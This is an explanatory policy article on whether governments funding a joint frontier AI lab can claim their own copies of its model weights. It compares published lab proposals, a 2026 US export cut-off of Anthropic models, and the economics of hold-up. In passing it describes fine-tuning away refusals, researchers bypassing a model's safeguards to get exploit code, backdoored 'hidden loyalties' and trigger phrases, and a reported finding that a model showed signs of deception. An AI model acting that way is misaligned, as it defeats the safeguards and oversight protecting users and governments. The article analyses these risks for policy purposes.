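# Member-State Claims to Copies of a Jointly Developed Frontier AI Model

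## What does a government have when it holds a model's weights?

A copy claim is a government's demand to receive and keep its own copy of an AI model that it paid for and built with other governments. The copy is a file containing the model's weights, the very long list of numbers that essentially makes up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Copy claims matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because the skills that make them useful to a ministry or a laboratory can also help someone attack a computer network.

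Governments would build a frontier model together mainly because most of them cannot build one alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities by itself. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It argues that mid-sized economies could still produce competitive models by pooling their chips, talent and data.

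As of December 2026, no joint lab (an organisation that several governments set up to develop a frontier model together) is running at frontier scale. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December with more than €1 billion, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Most of the debate over claims to copies therefore concerns proposals, and the evidence on how governments behave comes from older technologies such as reactors and aircraft.

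### From training run to file

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each weight is roughly the strength of one connection. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products, and passes a result to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense. To train a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction of the next word is from the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The program then repeats this with the next stretch of text.

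Training is expensive because it involves so many repetitions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the raw model by training it on selected examples and rewarding good answers. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

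EFAI's founding states plan to contribute 100 million chip-hours a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. If the states could free enough chips at once, they could instead use the whole year's contribution on a single three-month run with about 46,000 chips, which is at the low end of the range in the safety report. Catching up and keeping up with the leaders costs far more than one training run. In *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Soumaya Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for the EU to build a frontier model, mostly to make fun of the idea.

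What comes out at the end is small. Take a model with 2 trillion weights (leading developers seldom publish the true number) and store each weight in one byte:

2 × 10¹² weights × 1 byte = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes

At two bytes per weight, a more precise format, the file is 4 terabytes. Either version fits on one ordinary hard disk. The first copy costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while the second works exactly as well and costs only the price of a disk, perhaps a millionth as much. Unusually for a big joint project, every member could take home a complete copy and leave the original in place, whereas the states that pay for a particle accelerator cannot each take it home and so do not ask to.

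Running a finished model is called inference. The chips process a question through the model's layers to produce an answer, without changing the weights. They must keep the weights in memory throughout. Ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each can hold the 2-terabyte model, and a few more provide room for working data. Almost any government could afford this equipment.

### Five powers in one file

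A government can use the model without holding a copy. Under central access, the joint lab keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send questions and receive answers over a network, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Customers of the big AI companies mostly use models this way already. People who talk about "having a copy" often mean only being able to run the model, but holding the weights also lets a government inspect the model, modify it, pass it on, and keep it after a dispute.

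Even running the model is slightly different with a copy. A lab that provides central access sets the quotas, speed and filters, and it can read users' questions unless it restricts its own access to them. A defence ministry may object strongly to that. A government that runs the model in its own building does not have to justify its questions to anyone.

A government that holds the weights can inspect the model more closely than a user who reaches it through an API and sees only inputs and outputs. It can record the values computed in every layer as the model runs, alter some of them, and see how the output changes. Researchers use these methods to look for hidden or unwanted behaviour. But they cannot yet fully work out from the weights how a model will behave, so a government that inspects its copy may well be unable to determine with confidence whether the model is safe.

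Modifying the model mostly means fine-tuning it, which is further training on additional data that changes how the model behaves, at a small fraction of the original cost. A government could fine-tune its copy on national case law, a minority language or the paperwork of its tax office. It could also train away the refusals that the lab put in. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that anyone with the weights can do this with minimal cost and effort. It adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often fail to catch the change. Accidental weakening seems more awkward for a joint lab, since it can happen without any member intending harm. Some companies let customers fine-tune through an API, but the company can refuse the job and keeps the resulting weights, so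 the customer can modify and use the model only while the company allows it.

A government that holds the weights can pass them to a contractor, an armed service or another state. This onward transfer takes no skill. Publication, the broadest form of transfer, makes the model open-weight, so anyone may download the weights and gain the same five powers. Nobody can then recall the file, because every downloader can copy and redistribute it indefinitely. If a joint lab published the weights, a member's claim to a copy would also become pointless, because outsiders would get what the members had paid for.

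Central access also allows some copying through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires much of the stronger model's ability. An API supplies those outputs, but the lab can watch for a user who asks an enormous number of systematic questions and cut that user off, whereas a government with the weights can distil in private for as long as it likes.

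Central access lasts only as long as the provider, and the government with power over the provider, allow it. Abecassis and colleagues warn that states which rely on American or Chinese systems risk service restrictions and the selective withholding of the best capabilities. Caudron writes in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Washington cut off European access to the latest models of the American developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026. A government with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model after it falls out with the joint lab, but the copy stops improving. Developers keep updating a model after release by fine-tuning it further and connecting it to new sources of facts. The government would keep the last version it received, without these updates or the lab's next model.

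Once a government holds the file, the powers to run, fine-tune and share the model are hard to separate. A treaty can permit a member to do the first and forbid the other two, but all three use the same 2-terabyte file, and nothing in an ordinary file enforces the distinction.

### What the weights leave out

A government that holds a model's weights can adapt the model, but it cannot recreate it without the training data and training code. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers who release a model "openly" often withhold both. The government would also need people who know which training recipes failed and why, knowledge that is rarely written down. Without the data, it also cannot fully check what went into the model. The weights alone therefore give it only a weak start on building a successor.

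The weights are also only part of the product that people use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers often add filters that block harmful requests and answers, and software called scaffolding that lets the model plan ahead and act on other programs. None of this is in the weights, so a government that receives only the weights has to build its own version or get the lab's software as well. If it does neither, its copy runs without the protective filters that users of central access cannot remove.

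The main thing a government still lacks when it holds the weights is chips. About ten can run one instance of the example model, which might be enough for a small team of analysts. Serving a country requires thousands of instances at once, and each question now takes more computation because newer "reasoning" systems work through many intermediate steps before they answer. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported that the European Commission was offering €10 billion, and hoping for another €20 billion from private investors, for seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these could hold at most 10,000 instances of the 2-terabyte model. Together, the seven would more than double the computing power of the EU's 19 existing AI data centres, so for now few European governments could offer a frontier model to their whole population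 on public machines.

A state can rent the chips, but the Commission report that McNeil describes lists American companies as the EU's top five cloud providers, and warns that dependence on such providers exposes data to foreign access and puts continuity of service at risk. A European member that ran its copy on a rented American cloud would still depend on an American provider, and in a dispute with Washington it could lose the machines as quickly as it would have lost access to an API. If it had kept another copy at home, it would still have the weights and could look for somewhere else to run them.

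### Ownership, custody, use and the vote

When negotiators speak of a member's "share" in a joint model, they may mean legal ownership of the weights, physical custody of the file, a right to use the model, or a vote on whether and to whom the lab releases it. A state can have any one of these without the others.

| Position | Owns the weights | Has the file | May use the model | Votes on release |
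|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-owner that has left custody, use and decisions to its partners | yes | no | no | no |
| State that stores a sealed backup for the lab | no | yes | no | no |
| State that subscribes through an API | no | no | yes | no |
| State with a seat on the lab's board and nothing else | no | no | no | yes |

In October 2026 Canada committed up to $1.6 billion to an equity stake in the AI developer Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). A shareholder owns part of the company, but the company owns its models, so shares alone do not entitle a government to a copy of the weights. A joint lab with its own legal personality could work the same way. The members would own the lab and the lab would own the weights, so a member would be entitled to a copy only if the founding treaty granted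 that right.

By contrast, a government can have custody of the weights without any right to them. The host state, the member where the joint lab's main data centres are located, may have promised never to touch the weights, but its police can still enter the building and its courts can still issue orders to the staff. The other members can do neither, so a treaty that gives no member a copy treats the host and the rest less equally than it appears to.

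Rights of use are the weakest of the four once custody is lost. The American company Meta published its models' weights under a licence that prohibited military use. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway, and conclude that the technical accessibility of weights is a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions on them. A treaty between governments might be more binding than a public licence, but whoever holds the weights would still decide how they are used, and the other parties would find out only afterwards, if at all.

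If five members hold copies and vote four to one against publishing the model, the decision stands only as long as the outvoted member respects it, because that member can publish the model alone in an afternoon. But no later vote can reverse a decision to publish once someone has carried it out.

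## What have proposals for a joint lab said about who gets the weights?

A vote cannot enforce limits on a member that already has the weights, so the founders of a joint lab need to decide who will hold them. Published proposals range from keeping every copy inside the lab to routinely sending one to each partner. Some leave the choice to the founding governments.

In these proposals, analysts expect governments to demand copies of the weights but do not report that any has. Belfield (2024) puts this most directly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writing that participating states and companies "may want" the weights themselves, but names no government that has asked for them. There is also little to ask for yet, and the first serious claim may arise with EFAI.

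MAGIC (2023), an early proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, called for a multinational lab that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Several later proposals accept that a joint lab will have to compete with private companies. Having to compete probably makes it harder to refuse a paying member its own copy of the model, because some of those companies already publish the weights of models only months behind the best.

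### Licensed copies and the uranium comparison

Belfield's joint lab would be a partnership between the United States, its allies and the big Western AI companies, with its main data centres on American soil. Once it had trained a model, the lab could either give members central access, which lowers the risk of theft and misuse, or transfer the weights to a licensed national operator in each member state. The operator, a company or a public agency, would fine-tune the model for particular uses and run an API for users in its country. Belfield's reasons for licensing are that members would probably want it and that running the model in several countries is more efficient and gives users faster answers. Belfield does not choose between the two options, but would allow the transfer only if the operators' systems were secure enough.

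After each training run, the lab would move on to the newest generation of chips, and it could also sell or transfer its old ones to the licensed operators. This would help with the need for chips, which are the most expensive thing that a government with only a copy of the weights still lacks.

Belfield compares licensing to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to many power stations. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. An enrichment plant raises the share to the 3 to 5% that most power reactors use, while a bomb typically needs around 90%. The power stations get usable fuel without getting the plant, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts it. Belfield wants a similar agency for AI to inspect the licensed operators for copying, onward transfer, and fine-tuning that gives the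 model dangerous abilities.

The comparison with nuclear fuel works well for the institutions, with one producer, many licensed users and an outside inspectorate, but less well for the material. A power station that diverts fuel has less afterwards, so inspectors can check for losses by counting and weighing what remains. An operator that secretly copies a model's weights still has the original, and an inspector who finds it in place learns nothing about other copies. Fuel also runs out, so customers keep depending on the supplier. A model doesn't run out, but it does go out of date, so an operator that wants the next one has some reason to keep to its licence.

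The more serious problem is that misusing the model requires no step comparable to enrichment. The fuel a power station receives is a weak version of a dangerous material, and turning it into bomb material takes an enrichment plant of one's own, which is expensive and hard to hide. The licensed operator receives the lab's model at full strength, and its refusals can be removed with a cheap round of fine-tuning.

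*My recent lecture at Berkeley* sketches a plan that fits the comparison better. Its author, Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, imagines a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. A growing coalition of countries and companies would first protect the weights to the highest of the research institute RAND's five security levels, which is meant to resist the most capable states. Nobody could take the weights out of a data centre without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. The coalition would then work out how to make very capable AI safe, build it, and distribute "distilled versions" around the world. If members received the weights of those versions, they would hold something weaker than what the lab kept, as a power station does.

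### Access that narrows as the danger rises

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that access to the weights depend on how risky the model is. It describes a lab built around the EU, with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as natural founding members from outside the EU. The lab would begin by publishing its weights so that small companies could build on them without paying for the training. Once a model became too risky to publish, for instance because of its capabilities in cyberattacks or synthetic biology, the lab would license the weights to "qualified firms" in exchange for funding. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the lab would keep the weights and sell the model's answers through its own product team.

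The licences go to firms, not governments. A government could pay its share of the €30–35 billion that the lab would need in its first three years and never receive the weights, even if a company in its capital had a copy. The government might still be able to get them through that company, since a licence to a Dutch company, for example, puts the weights within reach of Dutch courts and police. A member without a qualified firm would not have this route, and smaller members are the most likely to be in that position.

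This arrangement also takes copies away just as they become most interesting to a defence ministry, and it might do so from the start. Abecassis and colleagues note that by 2025 the most advanced closed models had reportedly crossed the national security thresholds that call for strong protection of the weights. A joint lab that caught up with those models would probably skip the open stage for its best model, and perhaps the licensing stage too. The founders would then be agreeing to central access, with a promise of openness that applied only to weaker models.

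Petropoulos and colleagues propose that a board of member-state representatives, advised by independent experts, approve significant steps in distributing the models. Each country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Full members would have access to the models in the upper security tier, while partial members would get only less sensitive research and cloud-based products. Their blueprint does not explain whether full members' access could include a copy of the weights.

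Abecassis and colleagues promise members "guaranteed, cheap access" to the joint models but leave the form of that access to the founders. An endnote to their memo lists the options: the partnership could license the models, run them centrally for its members, publish them, or combine these. They assume licensing in the memo, but only for illustration. In another note, they suggest that licensing rights and access could grow with what each member contributes in money, chips, data or talent.

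The memo's reasoning makes this choice more urgent than its place in the notes suggests. The memo argues that defence planning and critical infrastructure should not rely on systems whose legal access someone else may revoke. This warning concerns foreign models, but a joint lab could also revoke a licence. A ministry that took the warning seriously would want to know where the weights were stored before it trusted the guarantee. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a single state can withhold a technology more easily than a group whose members have different interests. This gives members some reassurance, but less to one in dispute with all the others.

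### A treaty that keeps the weights in the lab

The most concrete rules are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note with a draft treaty. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note borrows from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but the draft includes numbers, so it can be checked, unlike most of this literature.

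Under the treaty the lab owns the models. Members get a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, in addition to what the treaty offers to well-behaved non-members, such as the chance to buy API access. A copy is not on the list. Releasing the weights counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes, and votes follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
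|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

If all the equity carried votes, the United States could block any release, but it could not approve one alone. With all eight other founders it would reach 67%, barely over the line. However, companies can buy equity and get no vote with it. Suppose that companies bought the entire 23%, that their shares dropped out of the count, and that the countries in good standing could vote with theirs. The American share of the vote would be:

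52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) = 67.5%

The United States could then release the weights over the objections of every other member. The same calculation applies at the start, before the lab has sold any of the 23%. Forethought probably does not intend this, since it describes the two-thirds rule as a meaningful constraint on American power. The main proposal would prevent it by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The treaty text, where this condition would matter most, omits it.

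Under the proposal, the lab would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Nobody could decrypt the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The treaty text omits this too. The arrangement is meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once they contain AGI, since half of the lab's computing power would be on US territory. A part would not let a founder run the model, so it would provide few of the things members want a copy for.

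The treaty's preamble also makes it harder to justify giving anyone a full copy, because it commits the lab to "secure" AGI. It defines this as models that nobody can steal, even through a state cyberattack, or realistically alter to make them unsafe. Ordinary weights fail the second test as soon as they leave the lab. Even a unanimous vote to hand out a dangerous model's weights would therefore seem to contradict the treaty's purpose. Better methods for making weights resist fine-tuning could change this.

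### A copy for every partner

Other proposals treat national control of a model as the reason to cooperate. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company in which middle powers share the expensive pre-training. Each country takes part through a "national entity", which may be an existing developer such as France's Mistral, a public laboratory or a new partnership. The entity adapts the model to the local language and culture, owns the result and runs it in local data centres. The paper compares these entities to flag-carrier airlines, which buy their aircraft from a common manufacturer and operate them as they please.

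This arrangement has nearly the same effect as giving a government a right to the weights, though Tan and colleagues do not present it that way. Post-training adjusts the base model's weights rather than replacing them. An entity that owns and runs its post-trained model in its own data centre therefore has a file it can copy that contains most of what the partners paid for together.

It is less clear whether outsiders would also get the base model. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan describe the same idea as a lab that makes a family of open-source base models freely available. They estimate that national labs and companies could then move up to 70% of their pre-training money into post-training, distribution and specialised uses. The longer brief is more cautious. It calls open source "a mode of production, not a business model" and mentions releasing the weights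 as one condition a regulator might attach to new investment. A member government that cares mainly about independence loses little if the base model is open, but one that hopes to earn back its investment might object to giving it away.

Project Tapestry has gone further than the other proposals because its partners have already exchanged weights. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs the project. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), four sites in India, Australia and the United States finished a first trial on 1 September 2026. They trained shared models by sending one another weights, without moving their training data.

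In Tapestry's design, each partner, or node, receives the base model and continues training it on data that it cannot or will not share. It can then return the changes in the weights for review. The core team merges the accepted changes into the base model and sends out the new version. Frequent merging seems to matter a great deal. In the trial, halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training the same made the result about a third worse. Tapestry could hardly keep the weights with the core team alone, because the partners would then have nothing to train.

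The design has a political purpose, which its architects call anti-capture. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), Christopher Nguyễn, one of the organisers, says, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". He wants the architecture to guarantee this, so that partners need not rely on policy alone. Any partner may also build a derivative of the base model that it fully owns and controls. No other proposal in the literature offers as much to a government worried about losing access.

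Of these proposals, the plan by the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* to send the base model to every node is the least tested against danger. According to its technical website, the project plans to begin with an existing open-weights model, which anyone can download, so the partners will have no secret weights to protect at first. It plans to move later to base models owned by the consortium. The project expected to have its own first base model, a small one, by the end of 2026, and to attempt frontier scale no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the chips and the money. Its governance and legal form are still being worked out. The partners are institutions, not states, although the Indian partner, BharatGen, has public funding. Nobody yet knows whether they would keep sending the base model to every node if the model could find serious weaknesses in a bank's software.

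### The rules side by side

| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | What members may do | What happens on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The lab, or the lab and licensed national operators | Mainly the US government, after consulting allies | Use an API; under licensing, operators also fine-tune and serve the model | Allies may withdraw; silent on copies |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Anyone, then licensed firms, then only the lab, as danger rises | Board of member states, by weighted supermajority for major decisions | Full members have access to sensitive models, in an unspecified form | Expulsion possible; silent on copies |
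| Abecassis and colleagues | Left to the founders | Left to the founders | Guaranteed access, in a form still to be chosen | Silent |
| Forethought | The lab; founders hold encrypted parts if feasible | Two-thirds of votes; the proposal adds two-thirds of founders | Vote, share profits, buy chips and API access | No withdrawal clause |
| Tan and colleagues | National entities hold their own post-trained models | Not specified | Adapt, own and run national models | Silent on shared weights |
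| AI Alliance | Every partner | Governance still forming | Train the base model; build and own derivatives | A "right to exit"; partners own their derivatives |

The last column has the most gaps, though finance ministries may read it first. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions, because it would not accept a deadlock or the risk of being outvoted. Allies could protect their interests by raising objections and, in the end, by leaving. The strength of that protection depends on what they can take with them. An ally with only central access would leave with nothing. If an ally's licensed operator has the weights, the ally can threaten to leave and keep using the model, unless the licence ends with membership and someone can ensure that the operator deletes the weights.

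Expulsion raises the same problem from the lab's side. Petropoulos and colleagues would allow the members to suspend a country's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology and finally expel it, for example for transferring technology without permission. These penalties would matter to a country that wants the next model, but a country that had given the current model's weights to others would still have its own copy after expulsion and would no longer be bound by the lab's rules as a member.

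## Why would a government insist on its own copy, and would one buy its trust?

A copy that lets a member ignore its expulsion also protects that member if the state hosting the model turns against it. No government has yet publicly claimed a copy of a joint model, so the best guide to why one might is how governments have reacted to depending on American models. Their most common complaint is that someone else can switch the model off, as the United States did in June 2026.

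### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos models from the start because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April it let about 50 organisations use the first version, Mythos Preview, to fix flaws in their own code before attackers found them. On 2 June it extended this programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It had also offered a place to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to work through the terms.

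The White House issued an executive order on the same day. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order's main provision as a voluntary preview in which developers would show their most capable models to the US government before any other partner, with a classified threshold determining which models counted.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of partners in the programme got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later the company received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its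 users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone but kept its other models running.

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

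Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that only approved American organisations could use it after 30 June. By the time ENISA began its tests, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, that ENISA did not get. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout.

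G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the unequal treatment. The Jerusalem Post reports that several delegations raised the matter around the opening dinner, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the order. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" (countries or companies) use advanced American models, chiefly for cyber defence.

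President Macron of France argued that the scheme would serve Washington too, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could stop at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Chancellor Merz of Germany told reporters that the technology's potential should be available to all countries, but also that Europe had to catch up (The National, 2026). According to RUSI's analysis, the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Washington has a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to new models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about its rules, and it is unclear whether the programme is connected to the talks at Évian.

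A working scheme would have made access more regular but not secure. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that Washington would still decide which allies to trust and how far, so one might get broad access, another limited access and a third none. A government whose access depends on another's trust can also lose that access if the two fall out.

### What the cut-off means for a joint lab

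The Europeans lost a service that a private American company was selling or had offered them. They had not paid for the training, owned no part of the model, and had no treaty right to use it. Members of a joint lab could have helped pay for the training, own part of the model, and be entitled by treaty to use it. The treaty could also forbid the host to suspend access, or at least require it to consult them first. A member that was cut off would then have a legal claim, although few courts would hear it within 19 days, the length of time Fable 5 was unavailable.

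The episode also does not show that Washington was trying to hurt its allies. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disputes that popular European reading in *The Anthropic episode*. The models were shut off in the United States too, and the government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them for everyone. Christakis thinks it used export controls, which distinguish by nationality, because they were the only legal tool it could apply immediately. Still, one government was able to withdraw a model from the whole world on undisclosed evidence, reportedly after a ninety-minute ultimatum.

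This seems right, and it is arguably worse for a joint lab than a deliberate attack on Europe would have been. A host can sincerely promise not to use access as a weapon. It is much less likely to promise to leave a model running when its security officials believe the model is dangerous, and many members would not want it to. A joint lab would also employ people from all its member states, so a similar order could lock many of them out of a model they had built.

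A member with its own copy could have kept using the model throughout. It could also have done so if the alarm had been justified, and without the new filter, which is not part of the weights. A government that wants to defend its hospitals from hackers may find this risk acceptable, but its neighbours bear some of it.

Threatening a cut-off would also give the host little leverage if the joint model were no better than its rivals. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, Michael Aaron Cody took the reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while users could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. If the joint model were far ahead, members would have more to lose, and the host's security officials would have more reason to restrict it.

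### Private questions and hidden loyalties

Privacy is another reason for a government to insist on its own copy. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a state with power over a model could copy sensitive data that foreigners send to the model and use it for economic or political advantage. They are especially concerned about public services, because citizens who distrust the foreign model their tax office uses cannot switch to another tax office.

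Models that find software flaws make the problem worse. If a ministry asks one to examine the code that runs its power grid, the answer is a list of ways to attack the grid, and anyone who can read the provider's logs can read that list too.

Providers have a good reason to keep logs, however. Anthropic had a policy of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, although customers disliked this, because it needed the records to detect and study attempts to bypass the safeguards. A joint lab that offered central access would want to do the same. A member that ran its own copy would gain privacy because the lab could no longer monitor its use, but the other members would have to take its word that nobody in its ministries was misusing the model.

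A government may also want to check that the model is not working against it. A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to favour one party in certain situations and otherwise behave normally. The host's engineers might, for example, train it to write slightly weaker encryption whenever a request appears to come from a foreign defence ministry. Someone could similarly sabotage the model by training it to give bad answers whenever a request contains a particular phrase.

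Under central access, a member can test the model as much as its quota allows, but it cannot be sure that the model it tested is the one it uses later. Having its own copy solves this part of the problem. The member can compute the copy's cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes, and compare it with the other members' fingerprints. If they match, the lab has given every member the same model. The member can also run its tests without revealing to the lab what it suspects.

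A government that tests its copy for a hidden trigger may still miss it. The trigger could be a phrase that no tester thinks to try, and examining the weights may not reveal it either. A copy is still useful because it makes some kinds of cheating impossible and others riskier, but it doesn't prove good faith.

Inspectors can do useful work without keeping a copy. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models before release, under voluntary agreements. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) reports that in July 2026 the institute found that Mythos 5 showed clearer signs of autonomy and deception than any model it had seen before. Two months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. An American official explained the policy to Politico: "Because they're American companies". *White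 House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the institute had already gone without Mythos 5.1.

The White House has since withdrawn the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The inspectors lost early access to some models for a few weeks, which may not have mattered much. But a member that distrusts the host cannot rely on inspections the host can postpone.

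### Adaptation, continuity and something to show for the money

Governments also want to adapt the model, and not only to their language and local paperwork. Abecassis and colleagues note that developers decide what to include in the training data, which behaviour to reward and which cultural norms the answers follow. Every application built on the model inherits those decisions. A member can change some of them by fine-tuning the model. Another hope in the memo is that companies in member states will build businesses on adapting the shared model. A company would be more willing to invest in such a business if the lab could not withdraw the model.

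A government might also want its own copy so that it would not have to negotiate for the weights if the lab closed. A new finance minister may not want to keep paying for a predecessor's project. If the lab closed while it held the only copy of the weights, the members would have to agree on who should get them, and the host would have the strongest position because the machines were on its territory.

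Having its own copy is a cheap safeguard for a government, but the copy soon becomes outdated. Mythos 5 was about three months old, and already superseded, when ENISA got to test it.

The last reason is political. A minister who has sent a few hundred million euros to a data centre in another country must explain to parliament what the country got in return. A copy in a national data centre is a better answer than a quota of API calls. Some governments and industries already want a model of their own. RUSI's analysis mentions a British coalition, including the arms maker BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

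Copies are an awkward way to repay members, though, because they cannot be scaled to each member's contribution as quotas and profit shares can. A state that paid 2% of the cost would receive the same file as one that paid 40%, and the larger contributor would probably object. The lab could reserve copies for members that paid more than a certain amount, but this would exclude the small members, which have the least power to resist the host.

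### Paying first and bargaining later

Most of these worries grow once a member has paid, because of what economists call the hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that is worth little outside a particular relationship, and the other then threatens to end the relationship unless it gets better terms. A contribution to a joint lab is this kind of investment, because it goes into a finished training run and chips in the host's data centre. Instead of money, the host might ask for a vote at the United Nations or help in a trade dispute.

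A country can join a joint lab as a full member, join as a partial member with access to weaker models, or stay out and use whatever it can buy or download. The figures below are invented and are in billions of euros over the model's useful life.

| | Full member | Partial member | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value of the models it can use | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Net gain if access is secure | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
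| Concession if the host can cut off access | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Net gain if the host can cut off access | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

The concessions assume that the host loses nothing by cutting off a member, and that the two sides split evenly whatever the member would lose. A full member that lost access would have to use the models that anyone can get, so its loss would be 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and it would give up half of that to keep access.

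Full membership is the best choice if access is secure, but if the host can cut off access, a full member ends up worse off than a country that never joined. A government that foresees this will choose partial membership and pay 0.5 instead of 2, or stay out if the lab offers only full membership. The lab loses most or all of the contribution even if the host would never have threatened to cut off access, because the government cannot be sure of that when it decides.

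Now suppose that full members receive a copy, and that the copy alone, with no updates and no next model, is worth 4. A cut-off would then cost the member only 5 − 4 = 1, and it would concede 0.5:

Net gain with a copy = 5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.5

This is better than partial membership, so the country joins fully. The copy is meant to weaken the host's threats, so the country may never run it. But the copy has to stay good, because on these figures full membership is the better choice only while the copy is worth more than 2.5. Once it is worth no more than publicly available models, the member is as exposed as it was without a copy.

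Other arrangements can provide some of the same protection. If members pay in yearly instalments, a host that pressures one of them may lose that member's next instalment. A host that wants partners for later projects also has a reputation to protect, as in Macron's argument, but with governments in place of customers. A treaty can promise access and set a penalty for breaking that promise, which may be enough for members that trust the host's courts.

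Copies also create a hold-up problem in the other direction. A member that has the file can stop paying and keep using it, which leaves the lab short of money for the next model. Most members would keep paying to get that model, but a member that thought progress was slowing down might not.

Washington did not ask its allies for anything in return for restoring access, so the June episode was not a case of hold-up between governments. But after it, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes some of these commitments as existing practice and others as its own proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the order influenced them. The members of a joint lab would still have reason to watch what their host asked of the lab, as well as what it asked of them.

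### Would members trust one another more?

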